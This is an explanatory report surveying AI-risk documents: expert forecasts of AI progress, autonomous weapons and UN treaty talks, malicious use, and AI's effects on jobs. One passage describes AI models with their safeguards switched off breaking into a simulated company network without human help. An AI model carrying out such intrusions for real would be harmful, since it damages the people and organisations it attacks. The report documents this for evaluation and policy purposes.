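LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, shows how the panel reacted to such surprises. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about AI's impact by 2040 on the "Technological Richter Scale", which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is for technologies of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is for those of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is for those of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, while the public's average barely changed. Because the same people answered, the increases reflect changes of mind, though modest ones. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

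The wave also asked about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms a highly skilled professional on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Because the date depends on its happening at all, the experts' overall probability by 2050 is only about

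0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

and they reach even odds some years later. This is rough, because medians don't multiply exactly. It is also another forecast of the panel's votes, with the same ambiguity as the 23 per cent.

One forecast was nearly met before the survey closed. METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that a model completes with 80 per cent success. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey wave began. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey ended, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

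### The Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a more systematic check, because its organisers scored forecasts on many subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the tournament, which brought together superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity from June to October 2022. By the time of the 2025 accuracy report, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the scores.

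Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6 per cent. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent and experts 24.6 per cent.

Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat trend extrapolation. For forecasts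 a few years ahead, a combined expert estimate is therefore more reliable than one expert's opinion, but a simple trend line may be as good as either.

### From capabilities to risk

The tournament's organisers also tested whether people who forecast well in the short run hold a particular view of long-run danger. Correlations between accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. But the questions covered nuclear weapons and climate technology as well as AI, so a good total score need not mean good judgement about AI.

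Experts forecast AI better than superforecasters and tend to worry about it more, but this doesn't establish that they also judge the danger better. Their forecasts may reflect a general habit of expecting their own field to advance quickly rather than insight into AI. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters on both the AI and climate questions, and came closer only on AI, where progress was fast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity, for example, cost 7.50 dollars a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected 4.50 and experts 3.50.

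Risk also depends on things that no benchmark measures, such as whether developers can control a system and how governments react to early accidents, so someone who predicts every FrontierMath score correctly could still be wrong about these.

Errors about capabilities can still affect risk estimates indirectly. Take the ninth LEAP wave's figures for a catastrophe by 2100, 10 per cent with rapid progress and 2 per cent with slow. Someone who accepts both and raises the chance of rapid progress from one in four to three in four should raise the overall risk from 4 per cent to

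0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 2% = 8%

The two conditional figures remain untested, though, and researchers don't always reason this way. Between 2022 and 2023, ESPAI's forecast dates moved closer while its average risk estimate fell.

Forecasts of extinction are almost impossible to score. Compare someone who puts the risk by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, the superforecasters' median in the tournament, with someone who puts it at 5 per cent. If humanity survives the century, the evidence favours the lower forecast by a factor of only

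(1 − 0.0038) / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 1.05

Forecasts of smaller disasters are more useful for checking how well forecasters judge risk. For example, LEAP's question about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage will have an answer by the end of 2050.

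## What do the documents say about weapons?

Most of the documents mention weapons, but the danger they describe has changed. In 2015, specialists worried mainly that armies might build machines that choose and kill targets on their own. By 2018, some worried as much that small groups could use ordinary AI software to break into computer networks or make a virus.

### Open questions in the 2015 agenda

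The weapons passage in the 2015 research agenda by Russell and colleagues consists entirely of questions, including whether lethal autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law, which protects people in war. This law requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military gain. The first requirement depends partly on machine perception, which was improving fast in 2015. The second requires someone to weigh a military advantage against human lives, and there is no formula for doing so.

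The agenda also raises the question of whether such weapons would make governments less reluctant to fight, or lead to "accidental" battles and wars. Suppose two countries patrol a border with armed drones that return fire automatically. One drone mistakes a sharp turn by a drone from the other side for an attack and shoots, the other side's drones fire back, and a battle starts before any officer knows about it.

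Russell and colleagues also raise questions about responsibility, including how to define "meaningful human control" over a weapon. They mention keeping a person "in the loop" to approve each attack, or "on the loop" to watch and intervene if needed. Neither arrangement guarantees meaningful control, since an operator with two seconds to stop an attack is on the loop but can do little. They take no position on a ban, but ask whether autonomy can be defined precisely enough for one and whether governments could enforce it.

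### The arms-race letter

Six months later, many of the same people took a position in an open letter, which Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, another AI researcher, announced on 28 July 2015 at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires. In *Open letter on AI weapons*, Tegmark (2015) counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people among the first signatories. The total is now 34,378.

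The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". An armed quadcopter that searches for people who fit a description would count. A cruise missile would not, and neither would a drone whose pilot makes every targeting decision. The argument for a ban has five steps:

1. Autonomous weapons will be feasible within years, not decades.
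2. If any major military power pushes ahead with them, a global arms race is "virtually inevitable".
3. Unlike nuclear weapons, they need no costly or rare materials, so every significant military power will be able to mass-produce them. They will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".
4. Cheap, plentiful weapons will reach the black market, and then terrorists, dictators and warlords.
5. These buyers will find them ideal for assassinations, for subduing a population and for killing members of one ethnic group.

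The signatories conclude that governments should ban "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

The first step has held up well. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes such weapons as "already a reality". The second step is an assertion, and the letter itself names cases in which countries held back, agreeing to prohibit chemical and biological weapons, nuclear weapons in space and blinding lasers.

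The third step supports the case for a ban but also makes it harder to enforce. Inspectors can look for enriched uranium because few places can produce it. A quadcopter that surveys crops and one that hunts people may differ mainly in software and what they carry. Chemical weapons are a closer comparison, since many ordinary factories could make the ingredients and most countries still respect the prohibition. But armies have often found chemical weapons of limited use, and they are unlikely to see drones the same way.

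The letter also appeals to researchers' own interests. It compares them to chemists and biologists who do not want to build weapons, and warns that colleagues who build weapons could cause a public backlash against the field.

### What the next documents left out

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, came out a year after the letter. It places military applications "outside the scope" because the panel was studying a North American city. Its preface adds that this is not meant to play down the need to monitor AI in warfare, including "potentially destabilizing developments". The explanation is reasonable, but the study's own committee had chosen the city theme, and Horvitz's 2014 plan had listed warfare among its eighteen topics. The report found that AI was no imminent threat to humanity, but its panel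 had not been asked to examine weapons.

The 2017 Asilomar principle on weapons reads in full, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." Unlike the letter, it does not call for a ban, so a government could endorse it and keep building the weapons on the grounds that its rivals had started the race. The softer wording suits a list that needed 90 per cent support. In an article about the principle, the Future of Life Institute (2017) asked readers whether an arms race was inevitable. The letter had given a conditional answer two years earlier.

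### What researchers are willing to support

According to the 2015 letter, most AI researchers have no interest in building AI weapons, but its signatures can't establish that. Better evidence comes from a 2019 survey of 524 conference authors, which Grace and colleagues cite. Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran the survey, received answers from about 17 per cent of the people they invited, and reported the results on military work in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

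The respondents overwhelmingly opposed AI researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. They objected less to other military work, especially software for logistics. They had little trust in national militaries to develop and use AI in the public interest.

Most of these researchers therefore seem to object to machines that kill rather than to all work for armed forces. Russell (2022), in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, likewise does not want to ban every military use of AI, and gives better detection of surprise attacks as a possible benefit. He began his campaign with talks at the United Nations and a visit to the White House. When these were not enough, he started a petition that 30,000 people signed and had the idea for a short film that millions have seen.

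The survey is weaker evidence about whether anyone will build the weapons. A government needs only a few hundred capable engineers, not the support of most conference authors, and people who already work on secret military projects rarely publish at NeurIPS.

### From armies to small groups

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) focused on the people who might misuse AI rather than on the weapons themselves. Its 26 authors, from universities, research institutes, civil society and industry, looked about five years ahead. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and more common, enable new kinds of attack, and make attacks more precise and harder to trace.

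The argument about cost starts from the fact that many attacks need skilled human labour. In "spear phishing", for example, a criminal studies one person and writes a message that this person is likely to trust. The cost of each success is

cost per attempt / share of attempts that succeed

Suppose a scam message takes 40 dollars' worth of work and one in a hundred succeeds. Each success then costs 4,000 dollars, so a victim with 500 dollars to steal is not worth targeting. If AI reduces the cost of a message to 10 cents, each success costs 10 dollars, and the same victim becomes profitable. This is true even if the criminal's motives stay the same and the AI system writes no better than a person.

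Brundage and colleagues divide the dangers into digital, physical and political. In one imagined physical attack, an assassin hides a bomb in an office-cleaning robot, the kind of machine Amodei and colleagues use to explain accidents. The robot is the same model that a finance ministry already uses, and it cleans alongside the others until it recognises the minister's face, then explodes. It selects and attacks a target without human intervention, so it meets the 2015 letter's definition of an autonomous weapon. But a ban on selling such weapons would not stop the assassin, who needs only a commercial robot and some software.

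The 2009 panel had already worried about criminals, and the 2015 letter had warned about terrorists. In the letter, terrorists get their weapons after armies have mass-produced them, but in the 2018 report they can adapt civilian technology directly, so the researchers who publish it bear more responsibility. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers consider possible misuse before they release their work, and discuss whether some results should stay private.

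### Biological and cyber risks

The 2026 International AI Safety Report states in its section on malicious use that AI systems can find weaknesses in software and write harmful code, and that criminals and groups linked to governments use AI in their operations. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 per cent of the weaknesses in real software. Defenders can use the same ability to find weaknesses and repair them.

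The report's evidence on biological and chemical weapons is less direct. General-purpose systems can provide relevant scientific information and advice on laboratory work. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make such weapons. That is a much weaker claim than finding that the models would help. A test may show that a model answers difficult questions correctly, but a novice would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. According to the report, it is hard to judge how much of an obstacle these remain.

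Part of the difference comes from what researchers can test. A cyberattack happens entirely on computers, so researchers can build a test network and let an AI system attack it from start to finish. Nobody can responsibly do the same with a biological weapon. Experts therefore have to combine separate evidence about knowledge, skill and access, and they can reasonably disagree about how to combine it.

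On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published the strongest such cyber result so far, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two OpenAI models broke into the institute's most difficult simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had not planted a way in, and the models had to do original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was 168 dollars. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded, and no model had beaten the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until April.

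The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were trying to stop them, and a mistake in the set-up gave them extra access at the start. So the result doesn't show that a criminal with an ordinary subscription could break into a well-guarded company. But it does support the main economic argument of 2018, because $168 would pay for only a few hours of a specialist's time.

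It is harder to say which evidence changed experts' minds. The Delphi panel that put weapons and cyberattacks level with the most severe risks finished its work in November 2025, and LEAP's ninth wave closed in June 2026, so neither reflects the December result. Neither asked the same people about weapons before and after a particular event. The documents suggest that demonstrations mattered more than arguments. Brundage and colleagues had to extrapolate from research prototypes, while the 2026 report could cite real attacks and developers' own test results.

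### AI targeting in the Iran war

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes the use of AI in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. It reports that Maven, a military AI system from the American company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and by 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

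Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2016 paper on accidents and now heads Anthropic, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. If a human does make the final decision, Maven is not an autonomous weapon under the 2015 letter's definition, and the letter's proposed ban would not have covered it.

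But the pace affects how much a human decision is worth. A day has 1,440 minutes, so if one team had checked 1,000 targets in turn, each would have received

1,440 / 1,000 ≈ 1.4 minutes

Twenty teams working in parallel would have had about 29 minutes per target. So how many people checked the targets, and what information they had, matters more than whether somebody pressed a button. In its August briefing to governments, Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, cites press coverage of the US military's use of AI in Iran, although its main demand concerns weapons that act without human intervention.

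### Could autonomous weapons spare civilians?

The main disagreement about autonomous weapons is whether they would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the best-known case that they could in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He argues that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of a target. It also feels no fear, anger or wish for revenge, and it may combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. Arkin compares robots with how people actually behave in battle rather than with perfect conduct, and he cites a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect.

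In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, the United States suggested that automation can make attacks more precise, help commanders see where civilians are, and disable munitions that miss their target.

The Red Cross replies that people who use autonomous weapons "likely will not know who or what will be struck", or when and where. A commander who does not know this cannot judge whether the harm to civilians will be excessive. Arkin's supporters can answer that a commander who sends out frightened soldiers doesn't know exactly whom they will shoot either. But a court can try a soldier for an unlawful killing, while responsibility for a machine's mistake may be spread among its commander, programmer and manufacturer.

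Some opponents would object even if the machines were more accurate. Human Rights Watch bases its argument on the Martens Clause, a provision of humanitarian law that protects people where no specific treaty applies. The clause refers to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience", and Human Rights Watch argues that weapons without meaningful human control violate both. This argument would not persuade someone who judges weapons only by how many people they kill.

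The 2015 letter accepts that machines can reduce casualties for the side that owns them, but warns that this makes it easier to go to war. Arkin's argument is about how each attack is carried out, while the letter's is also about how many attacks there will be. Both matter for the total:

civilian deaths = number of attacks × civilian deaths per attack

If a new weapon halves the deaths per attack but triples the number of attacks, total deaths rise by half. The black market described in the letter is another problem, because a warlord who wants to kill civilians will not install the restraint Arkin has in mind. Autonomous weapons could therefore reduce civilian deaths when a careful army uses them and still increase them worldwide.

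Neither side has good evidence about the totals. Armies seldom publish enough detail to compare autonomous and human-controlled attacks in similar conditions, and nobody can observe how many attacks would have happened without the new weapons. Arkin has supported a moratorium until the machines can meet his standard. He and the supporters of a ban therefore disagree more about what armies should be allowed to do later than about what they should do now.

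### The treaty talks

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. A group of government experts finished three years of work in September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the states agreed on a definition of the weapons, one of the 2015 agenda's requests. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the final report "significantly watered down", but noted that a record number of states now supported negotiations on binding rules.

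An earlier draft required "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to ThePrint. This phrase is easier to accept than "meaningful human control" because it lets the requirement vary by situation. A system that shoots down missiles approaching a ship might need only a supervisor, while a drone over a city might need someone to approve each attack. But each government would presumably decide for itself what a context requires.

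In August the UN and the Red Cross renewed a joint appeal for bans on some autonomous weapons and restrictions on others, according to Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026). Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that when the convention's members met in Geneva in November, about 100 states wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

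*'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites two EU diplomats who said Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, a month after the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed during the week. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his judgements are not neutral, but the successive drafts clearly show what the majority gave up.

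| Stage | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate by 2028 | A legally binding protocol |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mainly to codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Final text | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument of undecided legal status |

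ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Russia reportedly refused to accept the word "negotiate". Government experts will report back in 2028, when any state can still block a binding protocol.

The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reports that some campaigners now want a treaty outside the convention. The states that want binding rules could then agree on them without Russian or American consent. Such a treaty might make the weapons less acceptable and discourage companies from selling them. But it would bind only the countries that joined, and on the 2015 letter's reasoning, one major power that stays outside is enough to start an arms race. Members can also leave. Several European countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine ban, which states negotiated outside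 the convention in the 1990s, because they feel threatened by Russia.

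## What do the documents say about jobs and the economy?

Russell and colleagues put economics first in their 2015 research agenda, ahead of law, weapons and computer science. They listed four areas for research:

- **Forecasting the labour market.** Which jobs will machines take over, and in what order? What will happen to the wages of less skilled workers, creative professionals and people who work with information? The agenda warns that any rise in inequality may follow lines of race, class and gender.
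- **Other market disruptions.** AI systems may learn to predict how people and prices behave, which could upset finance, insurance and many consumer markets. The most exposed markets would be complicated ones that richly reward whoever can handle the complexity.
- **Policies for displaced workers.** The options include apprenticeships, building projects that need many workers, changes to taxes and the minimum wage, and a basic income. Some groups have never had to work, from ancient aristocrats to many citizens of Qatar today, and the agenda calls for research on what allows such groups to flourish.
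- **Better economic measures.** Average income may describe a heavily automated economy badly, and governments that rely on it could choose the wrong policies.

Average income can rise even when most people earn less. For example, if automation cut nine people's pay from 50,000 to 40,000 dollars while a tenth, who owned the machines, went from 50,000 to 600,000, the average income of the ten would nearly double. Official statistics can also miss gains, because they mostly record what people pay. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that American consumers got 172 billion dollars' worth of value a year from generative AI beyond what they paid for it, up from 112 billion a year earlier. Most of the tools were free or nearly free.

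### Forecasts for three speeds of AI progress

The 2015 agenda contains questions but no forecasts. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) provide many of the missing forecasts in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts received $100 an hour.

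Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts to take their survey, and only about 3 per cent completed it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' answers by experience and location to correct for this. This changed the results little, but as with ESPAI, the people who declined may have held different views. Nobel laureates and other well-known economists were also invited, but only two of them are in the final sample.

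The respondents considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, like LEAP's, for what AI can do by the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. With moderate progress, it can handle almost all of those that take five days. With rapid progress, it outperforms every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer service agent, and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenarios describe only abilities, so respondents had to judge how fast businesses would adopt AI. On average, economists gave slow progress a 39 per cent chance, moderate 47 per cent and rapid 14 per cent.

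The table shows median forecasts for 2050. The first number in each cell is the group's overall forecast, and the second is its forecast if progress is rapid. "AI experts" combines company staff and policy researchers.

| Group | Economic growth per year | Adults in the labour force | Wealth owned by the richest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent level | 2.4% | 62.6% | 71.2% |
| Economists | 2.5% / 3.5% | 58.3% / 55.0% | 75% / 80% |
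| AI experts | 3.0% / 5.3% | 60.0% / 54.0% | 75% / 80% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% / 4.0% | 58.2% / 54.6% | 74.5% / 75% |
| Public | 2.8% / 4.5% | 60.0% / 57.7% | 75% / 80% |

The median economist expected annual growth up to 2030 of 2.0 per cent if AI progress is slow, 2.6 per cent if it is moderate and 3.3 per cent if it is rapid. None of these rates would be unprecedented, since the American economy grew by about 4 per cent a year between 1951 and 1973. Economists explained their caution mainly by pointing to the decades businesses took to make good use of electricity and computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

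The gains would be uneven. By 2050, rapid AI progress would make the economy 25 per cent larger than in the economists' overall forecast, but the median household's income would be only about 7 per cent higher. Workers' share of economic output, now about 55 per cent, would fall to 52 per cent with slow progress, 50 per cent with moderate progress and 45 per cent with rapid progress.

Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would account for about 10 million "lost jobs" in the rapid scenario. They compare labour force participation in 2050 with slow progress (59.2 per cent) and rapid progress (55.0 per cent), and multiply the difference by the adult population:

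(0.592 − 0.550) × 270 million ≈ 11 million

They then round down. But participation counts people who have a job or are looking for one, so some of the 11 million might be people who retired early because they had become richer. The economists' combined forecasts also give roughly one chance in seven of a more worrying outcome than the median, with participation falling below 45 per cent by 2050 if progress is rapid.

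Economists nevertheless expect unemployment of only 6 per cent in that scenario, because the unemployment rate excludes people who have stopped looking for work. If 59 out of 100 adults work and 3 are looking for work, unemployment is 3 out of 62, or 4.8 per cent. If seven of the workers, more than a tenth, then lose their jobs and stop looking, unemployment rises only to 3 out of 55, or 5.5 per cent.

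### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about the economy?

Two people may forecast different economic growth because they expect different AI systems, or because they expect the same systems to have different effects. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues tested his claim by splitting up the variance of the forecasts (the average squared distance from the mean).

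Suppose Ann and Ben agree that the economy will grow by 3.5 per cent with rapid AI progress and 2.5 per cent without it. Ann gives rapid progress a 10 per cent chance and Ben gives it 30 per cent. Their overall forecasts are

Ann: 0.10 × 3.5 + 0.90 × 2.5 = 2.6

Ben: 0.30 × 3.5 + 0.70 × 2.5 = 2.8

Each forecast is 0.1 percentage points from the midpoint, so the variance is 0.1² = 0.01. Now suppose Ann and Ben agree that rapid progress has a 20 per cent chance, but Ann expects growth of 3 per cent with it and 2 per cent without it, while Ben expects 4 per cent with it and 3 per cent without it. In either scenario, each forecast is 0.5 percentage points from the midpoint, so the variance is 0.5² = 0.25, which is 25 times as large.

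Ann and Ben are also unsure of their own numbers. If each thinks growth could easily turn out 1.3 points higher or lower, this adds 1.3² = 1.69, far more than either disagreement. The economists' real forecasts show a similar pattern:

| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about outcomes within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
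| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about the effects of highly capable AI, not about whether it will arrive. The claim about arrival is well supported, but the claim about effects goes too far. In the second example, Ann and Ben both think rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth. They disagree about how fast the economy would grow without it, perhaps because Ben expects more immigration, yet the method counts this as disagreement about outcomes within a scenario. About two thirds of the 16.1 per cent comes from the slow and moderate scenarios, which the calculation merges. Economists do also disagree about AI's effects, since their growth forecasts for 2030 vary more with rapid progress than with slow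 progress.

Disagreement about AI progress also explains little of the variance in forecasts because most economists expect that progress to have modest effects. The study's appendix gives an invented example with larger effects. Two forecasters expect growth of 6 and 8 per cent with rapid progress and about 2 per cent otherwise, so differences between the scenarios produce 89 per cent of the variance. Cunningham may therefore be right about a wider debate that includes people who expect explosive growth, few of whom seem to have been in this sample.

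Economists showed the same pattern in a later survey. In February 2026 the median economist on the LEAP panel gave rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, twice the figure in the main study, but the median growth forecast for 2030 was still 2.5 per cent.

### What to do for displaced workers

The study also measured support for several policies in the 2015 agenda. Among economists, 72 per cent supported paying for displaced workers to retrain, 37 per cent supported a basic income of 1,000 dollars a month, and only 14 per cent supported a guaranteed government job. The public also supported retraining, but was more supportive than economists were of the basic income (48 per cent) and the job guarantee (57 per cent).

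Economists' forecasts don't fully explain these preferences. They expected the job guarantee to raise labour force participation more than any other policy, and still supported it least. They expected a basic income to leave growth unchanged and lower participation by two percentage points. That drop could include parents who used the money to stay at home with a baby, so the forecast is not an answer to the 2015 question about how people without jobs can flourish. Several economists also doubted that retraining could keep up if AI learned new jobs faster than people did.

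### Jobs and economic power in the consensus reports

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects AI to automate many cognitive tasks, especially in office work. It found no effect on total employment so far, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. The report gives no probability for mass unemployment. The Delphi panel estimated an 11 per cent chance that "inequality and unemployment" would cause a catastrophe within five years, though on a scale that counts lost wages as harm.

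None of the 12 takeaways Smith lists from the One Hundred Year Study's 2026 report mentions employment, but two concern money and ownership. The study's panel found that investment in AI infrastructure was supporting parts of the American economy, dominating capital markets and raising fears of a financial bubble. It also found that a few American and Chinese organisations control the most advanced development, which raises the question of who will own the technology and have access to it. The Delphi panel shared this concern and placed power centralisation among the five most severe risks.

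Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that the panel attributes more than 15 per cent of American stock market gains in 2025 to one chipmaker, Nvidia. The panel also judges that "AI is not yet paying its way", because the benefits don't show up in economic statistics or companies' returns. In the 2015 agenda, AI was expected to disrupt financial markets by predicting them. So far, the more visible effect has been heavy investment in AI, and a fall in investors' expectations could lead to job losses even if AI replaces no workers.

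Ownership also affects how much harm job losses do. If an AI system replaces call-centre workers in the Philippines and the profit goes to a company in California, the Philippine government loses income tax and may be unable to tax the profit. Karger and colleagues cite an argument by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that AI could close off the paths by which poorer countries grew quickly in the twentieth century, but their survey covers the American economy, so it can't be used to test this.

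### The record so far

The best-known evidence of job losses comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to less exposed occupations, after accounting for shocks that hit whole companies. Employment of experienced workers stayed stable, and the losses were concentrated where AI replaces tasks rather than assisting with them.

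Even a loss of this size barely shows in national totals. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), these young workers made up 7.4 per cent of employment in the payroll sample. If all of them had worked in exposed occupations, the loss would have been

0.16 × 7.4% ≈ 1.2%

of all jobs, and the true share is smaller.

It is also unclear how much of the decline AI caused. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, mentions other studies that found weaker hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain from 2022. But ChatGPT came out at the end of that year, and interest rates were already rising. Danish researchers cited by Karger and colleagues found a similar decline among young workers, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted generative AI. This weakens the UN panel's suggestion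 that different institutions explain the contrast between the two countries. In an August 2026 note on the payroll study, Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) accepts that it is legitimate to question what caused the decline and how well the sample represents the wider economy, and does not treat any single study as definitive.

Using newer data, Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026, compared either with earlier summers or with older graduates. The result held when they added people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. It doesn't contradict the payroll study, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop and count as employed.

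Statistics for the whole economy are even harder to interpret. According to Karger and colleagues, output per hour was growing by about 1.9 per cent a year in 2025. For 2030, their economists forecast 2.0 per cent if AI progress is slow, 2.5 if it is moderate and 3.2 if it is rapid. The 2025 figure is closest to the slow forecast, but that may be because businesses have not yet adopted what AI can already do.

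There is evidence for such a delay. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Stanford HAI reports that 70 per cent of surveyed organisations use generative AI, but this includes organisations that use it in only one department. Carollo and colleagues also think the recent improvement in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI.

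Economic growth is not a clearer guide, because part of it comes from building data centres. Carollo and colleagues find that investment in them has risen sharply. That spending counts towards growth as soon as it happens, whether or not the centres ever make anyone more productive.

Workers' share of income can also be a misleading measure of AI's effect. The economists expect it to fall even if AI progress is slow, and it can fall without job losses. If total pay rises from 50 to 51.5 while national income rises from 100 to 104, workers earn more, but their share drops from 50 to 49.5 per cent. AI could lower the share by replacing workers or by bringing large profits to chipmakers, but higher profits in industries unrelated to AI could also lower it. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would need to know what pay and profits would have been without it.

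### Will people run out of work?

One view is that AI will eventually displace all human labour. When earlier machines took over some tasks, people could move to others, but an AI that can do every task could also do any new kinds of work. The cost of AI would also limit wages. If an AI system can do an accountant's work for 5 dollars an hour, few employers will pay a person more, and that limit falls as computing gets cheaper. Karger and colleagues describe a model by Korinek in which the economy can grow by more than 18 per cent a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute the gains.

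The opposing view is that businesses will adopt AI slowly and that people will move into other work. Suppose a nurse spends half her day on paperwork. If AI takes over all of it, she can see at most twice as many patients, because the rest of her work still takes time. Her skills with patients become more valuable. Hospitals would then need half as many nurses if the number of patients stays the same, and just as many if it doubles. Economists in the 2026 study expect care and service jobs to grow from 46 to 57 per cent of the labour force by 2050 if AI progress is rapid.

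Supporters of this view add that even if machines are better at everything, people can keep working as long as computing power is scarce and its owners reserve it for the most valuable tasks. Critics reply that companies can build more chips, while training another accountant takes years. The nurse example also depends on AI being unable to do the other half of her job, but in the rapid scenario robots surpass people at most physical tasks.

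The two views are therefore compatible for the next decade and conflict mainly about what follows. AI researchers seem undecided too, since their forecast dates for machines that can do every task and machines that can do every job are 69 years apart. If AI is displacing workers, job losses among the young should spread to experienced colleagues, and wages in exposed occupations should fall. If the economy is absorbing the shock, young people should find other work at similar pay. So far experienced workers have kept their jobs and wages in exposed sectors have held up, but the payroll study's data end in September 2025, and AI systems have improved a lot since then.

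## How do the documents justify safety research?

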